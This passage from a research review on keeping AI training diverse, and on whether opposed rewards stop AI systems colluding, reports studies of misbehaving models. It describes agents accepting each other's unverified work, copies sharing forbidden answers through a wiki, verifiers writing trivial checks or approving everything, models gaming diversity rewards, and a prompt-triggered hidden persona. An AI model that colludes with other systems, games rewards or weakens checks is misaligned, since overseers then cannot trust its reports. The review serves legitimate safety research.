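A pool helps only if its members differ. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with small neural networks in cooperative games, where the pool supplies partners instead of opponents. In one game, two agents score by meeting at any of four equally good landmarks. The researchers built five pools of four agents each, training the agents in a pool from different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the chance events during training. On average, a pool covered only 2.8 of the four landmarks, and in one pool all four agents had settled on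 the same one.

This is close to what chance predicts. Four agents that each picked a landmark at random would cover 2.7 on average, so the duplicates don't require a shared bias. The agents in a cooking game do seem to have shared a bias. All 20 spent most of their recorded actions fetching onions or putting them in the pot, and serving soup made up 0 per cent of each agent's actions. A new agent trained with these partners never learned to load onions, because its partners always did it. It scored zero with partners that could only serve.

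Adding checkpoints from earlier in the same training runs gave the new agent 12 partners instead of four, but its average score with unfamiliar partners was no better. The older versions mostly followed the same strategy with less skill. A developer who fills a pool with past versions of one language model could have the same problem.

One remedy, CoMeDi, rewards each new partner for playing well with a copy of itself and badly with the existing partners. A new partner could earn this reward by deliberately failing whenever the other player isn't a copy of itself. To prevent this, CoMeDi also has the new partner start some games with an existing partner, then replaces the existing partner with a copy of the new one and rewards good play from that point on.

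Teiletche and colleagues instead had a language model describe different styles of play and write a program for each. They then trained an agent with these programs as partners, pairing it most often with the ones it did worst with. With four partners, the hardest appears in 40 per cent of games and the easiest in 10 per cent. In the cooking game, the agent scored an average of 121 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 86 for CoMeDi and 63 for the pool of random seeds, though scores varied widely between runs.

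A further test kept the pool at eight partners and changed only how many distinct styles they had. The agent scored about zero with its worst partner when there were one or two styles, and as much as 39 on average when there were more. This is good evidence that differences between partners matter, not just their number. However, the test involved cooperation between small game-playing networks, so it doesn't show how many distinct opponents a language model would need.

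### Rewarding an answer for being different

A critic that sees one answer at a time cannot penalise repetition, but a reward that compares answers can. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, sample several answers to each prompt and use a classifier to decide which pairs mean the same thing. Their method, DARLING, sets the reward for an answer to

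quality × share of the other answers that differ from it.

Suppose a model writes four metaphors for time. Three compare it to a river and have a quality of 0.8, and one compares it to a thief and has a quality of 0.6. Each river metaphor differs from only one of the other three answers, so its reward is 0.8 × 1/3 = 0.27. The thief metaphor differs from all three, so its reward is the full 0.6. This reward therefore favours the thief metaphor, even though training on quality alone would favour the river metaphors.

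Thief answers do not crowd out river answers, because their reward falls as they become more common. If a share q of the answers are rivers and the rest are thieves, a river earns 0.8 × (1 − q) on average and a thief earns 0.6 × q. The two are equal when q is about 57 per cent, and training pushes the policy back if it moves away from that mixture. A fixed reward for quality does not have this effect. Because the rule multiplies quality by difference, a wrong answer to a maths problem earns nothing, however unusual it is.

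Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 user prompts and compared DARLING with GRPO, which used quality alone.

| Model | Training | Win rate, judged by GPT-4o | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| | GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| | DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| 70 billion parameters | None | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| | GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| | DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

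DARLING mainly prevented the smaller model from losing variety, while it made the larger model more varied than it had been before training. Part of the gain in quality came from another change, because DARLING also omits the step in which GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. Omitting that step alone from GRPO raised the smaller model's win rate to 52.6 per cent, accounting for more than half of the improvement, but increased the number of distinct answers only to 2.28.

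On competition maths, DARLING raised a 4-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy from 23.4 per cent under GRPO to 26.9 per cent. The chance that at least one of 128 attempts was right rose from 53.4 to 61.0 per cent. The second increase suggests that the model used a wider range of approaches, but the researchers did not count them.

The classifier is another grader, and a policy may learn to exploit it. Li and colleagues replaced it with a simpler measure, the share of four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer. The maths model then learned to earn the variety reward by switching languages or adding remarks about how hard the problem was, without providing another way to solve it.

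### Giving each answer a numbered role

MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, samples six answers to each prompt, each with a different instruction from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The roles have no description and share one set of weights. An answer earns a reward for quality and, if its quality passes a threshold, a further reward for its distance from the most similar of the other five:

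d = (1 − s)/2,

where s is the embedding similarity between the two answers. The threshold depends on how well the untrained model does on the same prompt. Penalties discourage long answers, mixed languages and mentions of the role number.

MoDA penalises duplicates more than DARLING does because it compares each answer only with the nearest one. If two of the six answers are identical and the other four are all different, each duplicate still gets 80 per cent of the possible credit for difference under DARLING, but none under MoDA. Two roles that move apart both increase their distance, so their rewards are not opposed as a generator's and a critic's are, although the paper describes the roles as competing.

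The researchers compared MoDA with DARLING and with DivPO, which trains a model to prefer rare good answers to common poor ones. All three methods started from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with its reasoning mode off.

| Training | Average embedding distance, open-ended tasks | Accuracy, seven standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.164 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, same prompts as MoDA | 0.312 | 57.9% |
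| DARLING, original recipe | 0.229 | 62.7% |
| DivPO | 0.271 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.419 | 73.2% |

MoDA did best on both averages, but not on every task. When the models had to propose a future scientific paper, MoDA's distance was 0.176, hardly above the untrained model's 0.155. DARLING reached 0.541 on that task, though with much lower quality. With reasoning turned on, MoDA tripled the distance on one set of creative prompts, but the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

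A published example shows why embedding distance needs to be checked by reading the outputs. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the untrained model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six MoDA roles named six different books, but four of the titles contained the word "night", and *The Night Fire*, a crime novel, is a less obvious choice for such a list.

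Training affected the variety of answers more than the role numbers did. MoDA's answers were 77 per cent further apart than those of the untrained model with the same role prompts. Training with a reward for quality alone made the answers less varied than the untrained model's. The most varied answers came from rewarding only difference, but accuracy with the role prompts then collapsed.

Kong and colleagues had a similar failure when they tried to stop conversations from narrowing. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for moving away from recent rounds, the start of the conversation and the other agents' replies, with no reward for quality. Separate conversations became less alike because each degenerated into its own kind of nonsense. One mostly repeated the English and Chinese words for "next step". The researchers do not count this as a remedy. A quality threshold like MoDA's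 might have prevented the nonsense, but they did not test one.

### How the methods compare

DARLING and MoDA reward variety directly and need no opponent, so they are the natural baseline for any claim that an adversarial method makes outputs more varied. Their papers compare them with ordinary reinforcement learning and other diversity rewards, but not with debate or a prover-verifier game. A test that counts distinct correct methods under debate and RLAIF could include DARLING as a third condition. A developer could also combine a critic that lowers the reward for wrong answers with a measure of difference that lowers it for repeated ones.

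| Method | Kind of diversity | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation among untrained agents | Varied outputs | Topics narrowed, even with mixed model families | Running several models |
| Multiagent finetuning | Varied outputs across agents | Agents stayed different over five rounds, and accuracy rose | Training and running six models |
| Pool of random seeds or past versions | Varied strategies across the pool | Members often repeated a strategy in small games | Many training runs or saved models |
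| Partners written by a language model | Varied strategies across the pool | Better results with unfamiliar partners in small games | Writing and testing each program |
| DARLING | Varied outputs from one model | 5.49 distinct answers, compared with 2.08 under GRPO | A classifier that compares answers |
| MoDA | Varied outputs across numbered roles | Average distance of 0.419, compared with 0.164 before training | A quality model, and a separate prompt for each role |
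| Co-trained attacker and defender | Opposed incentives and varied outputs | 4.6 effective tactics, compared with 1.9 against a fixed defender | Training two roles, and a reliable classifier |
| Debate | Opposed incentives | More accurate answers than RLAIF; variety not measured | Slower training, and rules to restrain the critic |
| Prover-verifier game | Opposed incentives | More legible solutions; variety within a role not measured | An answer key, and a new verifier each round |
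| Judges from different model families | Independent errors | 21 judges worth about 2.7 votes, compared with 1.8 within a family | Running several judges |

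## Whether opposed rewards prevent collusion

Besides improving answers, opposed rewards might mean that people need not trust any single AI system, because systems with different incentives may expose one another's mistakes and deceptions. This check fails if the systems collude, meaning that they cooperate in a way that defeats it.

### The case for checks and balances

In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that opposed rewards can discourage collusion. A model rewarded for answers that people rate highly will look for any answer that gets a high rating, but an auditor can be rewarded for finding compelling arguments that such an answer is misleading. Karnofsky adds that a model with unintended aims might keep quiet about a software security flaw in case it proves useful later. But if the model's whole reward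 comes from finding and patching flaws, it loses reward by keeping quiet. Keeping quiet is riskier still if several such models compete, because another might report the flaw first.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that developers can choose conditions under which collusion would fail. The table compares five of his conditions with how Kenton and colleagues ran debate.

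| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Debate between two roles of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Two roles |
| A plan that survives defectors | A plan that needs everyone | One critic can spoil it |
| Similar actors | Diverse actors with adversarial objectives | Opposed rewards, but the same weights |
| Free communication | Restricted communication | Each role reads the other's text, but not its private reasoning |
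| Repeated decisions and visible actions | Single decisions and little visibility | Each debate starts afresh, but training repeats the game |

Drexler's sixth condition is whether all the actors know these facts about their situation. Debate in this form has opposed rewards but little of the diversity he wants. He would have separate, competing systems propose, criticise, carry out and oversee a plan, and have people choose the plan.

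### The objection and Drexler's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject the whole approach in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* They expect AIs that are smart enough to matter to collude. They compare the approach to a few children governing a city of feuding sociopaths by paying informers from a treasure chest, which works only until the sociopaths can take the chest. They also see a dilemma in choosing monitors, which must be clever enough to understand the other systems' tricks but not clever enough to betray people themselves. And if the work is to make a superintelligent AI safe, they argue, misaligned systems that help finish it lose their last chance at power, so those systems would search hardest for a deal just when people most needed them to compete.

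Opposed rewards don't rule out collusion, because a reward influences a model's goals without determining them. Training reinforces behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. An auditor might report errors because it cares about accuracy, because it wants approval, or because reporting keeps it in use until it can pursue something else. In the last case, it might share an interest with the system it audits even though their rewards were opposed throughout training. Karnofsky accepts that such an auditor could serve its own aims best by withholding the most important warnings. Kenton and colleagues' test doesn't settle whether opposed rewards prevent collusion, because they only prompted the generator to hide errors.

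Drexler replies that to show checks among AIs can't work, a critic would have to show that collusion defeats every possible arrangement, not just some of them. He agrees that copies of one model might support one another's deceptions. He proposes treating copies as a single source of information where that matters, and giving adversarial roles to systems that are not copies. He adds that a system clever enough to infer that it has potential allies would also infer that some of the other systems are unlike it and have reasons to expose it, so approaching them would be risky.

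The logical point is sound, but it gives limited reassurance to a developer, who needs evidence about the particular arrangement they are building. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how capable systems must be before diversity stops mattering, so experiments on current models can't refute their claim. Such experiments can still show which of Drexler's conditions make a difference, including whether opposed rewards do.

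### Helping an opponent within one debate

In the average-speed example, a critic that does not challenge the wrong answer gives up a reward of 0.5, which goes to the generator instead. Because the two rewards have a fixed total, no agreement can increase both.

This protection disappears if the designer lets the debaters' total reward vary. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives the example of rewarding both debaters when both answers seem good, which gives each an incentive not to expose the other. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, to avoid training a model purely to persuade. They point out that both debaters could then tell lies that sound consistent, because there is no prior definition of honesty to check their statements against.

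A verifier with no opponent can fail in a similar way. *Sci-CoE* (2026) considers a verifier that earns reward when solutions pass its checks. It can write trivial checks, such as ones that look only at the format, so that nearly everything passes. The solver then gets high rewards from which it learns nothing. The solver and verifier don't need to coordinate for this to happen, because easy checks raise the verifier's reward without lowering the solver's.

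### Favours exchanged across debates

Two debaters who meet repeatedly would gain nothing by taking turns not criticising each other's wrong answers. Suppose A offers the wrong answer in one debate and B does so in the next. If each spares the other, each earns 0.75 as generator and 0.25 as critic, for a total of 1. If both criticise properly, each earns 0.25 as generator and 0.75 as critic, which also totals 1.

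An agreement to stay silent also doesn't reduce the two models' overall reward as long as both keep to it, so models with some other reason to cooperate could do so. Training works against this because it scores each debate separately. A critique that breaks the agreement earns 0.5 more than silence, so training makes such critiques more likely. But the policy has to produce one before training can reinforce it, and the safety case by Buhl and colleagues likewise depends on training coming close enough to equilibrium.

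Experiments on repeated interaction have mostly used rewards that aren't opposed. In Shi, Zhang and Yang's (2026) game, two agents each complete a task and review the other's work, over ten episodes that both remember. A reviewer may accept the work only after reading the other agent's complete work log, but the log is too long to send, so following the rule means always rejecting. Each correct verdict earns both agents 10 points. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that an untrained Qwen model did its own task correctly 87 per cent of the time. Accepting without reading the log therefore earned an average of 8.7 points per verdict, and rejecting earned 1.3. Both agents accepted in 65 per cent of episodes, though never in the first.

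Luo and colleagues call this collusion, but an agent gains by accepting no matter what its partner does. Much of it may be two agents separately learning that guessing earns more reward than following the rule. Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* (2026) offers some support for this reading. When he let three colluding models send complete logs and planted faulty work, they accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. Agents loyal to a partner would have accepted its faulty work. Drexler lists restricted communication as an obstacle to collusion, but here the restriction caused the problem by keeping evidence from the reviewer.

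After Cahyono told the agents that rewards had stopped, pairs of agents from the three models still accepted each other's unverified work in 56, 100 and 97 per cent of episodes. When there was no reward, replacing one agent with a fresh copy ended the mutual acceptance, because the new agent always rejected its partner's work. When the reward was still in place and the replacement came from a different model, the pair was colluding again within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion every time. This supports Drexler's preference for single decisions without a history, at least for habits that models pick up during a conversation. Erasing a transcript would not remove a habit learned in training.

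Whether training would produce collusion may depend on the algorithm. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) studied sellers that can earn more by tacitly keeping prices high. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's long-run earnings, reached such arrangements. Policy-gradient training, the family that includes the methods used for debate, reached none in 265 checks on a simplified version of the market. When the researchers installed an arrangement in a language model playing itself, further training destroyed it within 250 rounds. The result covers one market and one training budget, but it suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't readily discover long-run arrangements.

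### Number, diversity and capability

Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) directly tested two of Drexler's conditions in *More than Independent*. Copies of a model took a quiz, each with notes that held only some of the answers. The prompt forbade sharing, but all the copies could write to a wiki. One copy could benefit from another only if both happened to choose the same page. The collusion rate is the share of answers missing from a copy's notes that it got right after reading them on the wiki.

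Averaged over five models, the collusion rate rose from 17 per cent with 2 copies to 56 per cent with 128. More copies made collusion easier because any two could benefit without the rest, so a copy that obeyed the rule did not stop the others. Drexler's condition about numbers therefore seems to need his condition about defectors. A hundred auditors are a strong check if any one of them can raise the alarm, but not if any two can break the rules unnoticed.

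Swarms that mixed Qwen3-8B with Gemma 3 27B colluded less than the weighted average of the two models' separate swarms, because the two models tended to choose different pages. Copies of a single model chose the same page because they were the same model, without needing to agree on it.

Neither experiment shows collusion rising steadily with capability. Across 14 models in the quiz, collusion didn't increase with accuracy on a general knowledge test. Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded in the quiz when the prompt stated the rule, but it colluded in 82 per cent of episodes in the peer-review game. In that game, an agent that followed the rule repeatedly received feedback that its verdict was wrong, which didn't happen in the quiz. For current models, the incentives in a particular set-up seem to matter more than general ability. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with far more capable systems,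 which might reason their way to cooperation without such feedback.

### Two roles in one set of weights

When one model plays both debaters, its total reward from each debate is 1 whichever side wins, so the model as a whole has no incentive to favor either side. The two roles are opposed only because training assigns credit to each one separately.

This separation can be incomplete, because an update to one role changes the weights that the other uses. Luo and colleagues found that when they trained an agent only on its reviewing and communication, its success rate on its own tasks fell from 85.8 to 80.8 per cent. When they rewarded the task work as well, it reached 86.7 per cent.

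*V1* warns about empty solutions, which show how a leak could become cooperation. One model both writes programs and scores them in pairs, and its training objective is the sum of the two roles' objectives. If both programs in a pair are empty, the model can earn the full reward as verifier by scoring each as wrong with complete confidence, though it earns nothing as generator. To prevent this, the researchers train the verifier only on pairs that contain at least one correct program.

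In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer requests and mark its own answers against a checklist. Its reward was the share of items it marked as met, so it could raise the reward by answering better or by marking more leniently. After 400 steps, its score on a rule-checked test of instruction following had fallen from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent, which the researchers attribute to the verifier approving almost everything. They stabilised training with labelled examples and a penalty for indiscriminate approval. A critic with an opposed reward would have lost by approving everything, so opposition might have prevented this collapse.

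But a verifier can also fail without helping the generator. In a baseline that *CoVerRL* (2026) tested, the verifier came to reject every solution, and accuracy after revision fell from about 45 per cent to almost zero. Changing the algorithm and giving the verifier equal numbers of positive and negative examples prevented this collapse.

The obvious precaution against collusion is to give each role its own model weights. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write programs and another to write tests that break them. They argue that a single model in both roles would write easy tests for its own code, because the reward for passing would make up for the penalty for weak testing. But separation didn't help without opposed rewards. When they rewarded the separate tester only for valid tests and not for finding faults, its tests became trivial.

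The benefit of separating the roles is less clear. With the smallest models, the two-model system scored 56.95 per cent on programming tests, compared with 55.88 for a single model in both roles. But the single model had to write its tests without seeing the code. When the researchers hid the code from the separate tester too, the score fell to 55.00, so the advantage seems to come from reading the code. Testing the claim about collusion would require comparing the two-model system with a single model that can read its own code.

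### What would count as a test

The larger hope is that a model trained to expose an opponent's errors will also expose errors when it isn't rewarded for doing so. Accuracy within debate can't show whether it will, and Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on scheming and deception to future work.

One reason to doubt that opposed rewards prevent collusion is that what a model learns can depend on the prompt used in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on answers that would normally have led them to identify as Hitler, but with a prompt asking them to answer personal questions as a well-known twentieth-century person might. Afterwards, none of the models identified as Hitler without a prompt, but they did so 90 per cent of the time with the training prompt. Close paraphrases of that prompt also brought the behaviour back. A critic's vigilance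 could likewise depend on a prompt that tells it to criticise.

Luo and colleagues come closest to testing transfer. They rewarded agents for basing verdicts on evidence, so accepting work without the log always lost a point. Mutual acceptance fell from 65 to 1 per cent of episodes. When paired with an untrained agent, the trained one accepted unverified work in only 8.5 per cent of its verdicts, and the improvement persisted when the rule was reworded. However, the game was still the same, and the reward was not opposed. The method also needs a mechanical check that the evidence arrived.

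A test of opposed rewards could start with several copies of one model. One copy would train as both debaters, two would train as a generator and a critic with separate weights, and a fourth would learn to criticise from an answer key, with no opponent. All of them would then review work in an unfamiliar task, under a new prompt, where approval is rewarded more than reporting a fault. The researchers would need to count false alarms as well as real faults, since a critic that has learned to nitpick would report everything. They would also need to vary whose work each model reviews, because a model might be lenient only towards its own copies. If the debate-trained model reported more real faults than the one trained from the answer key, the opposition itself would be part of the reason.
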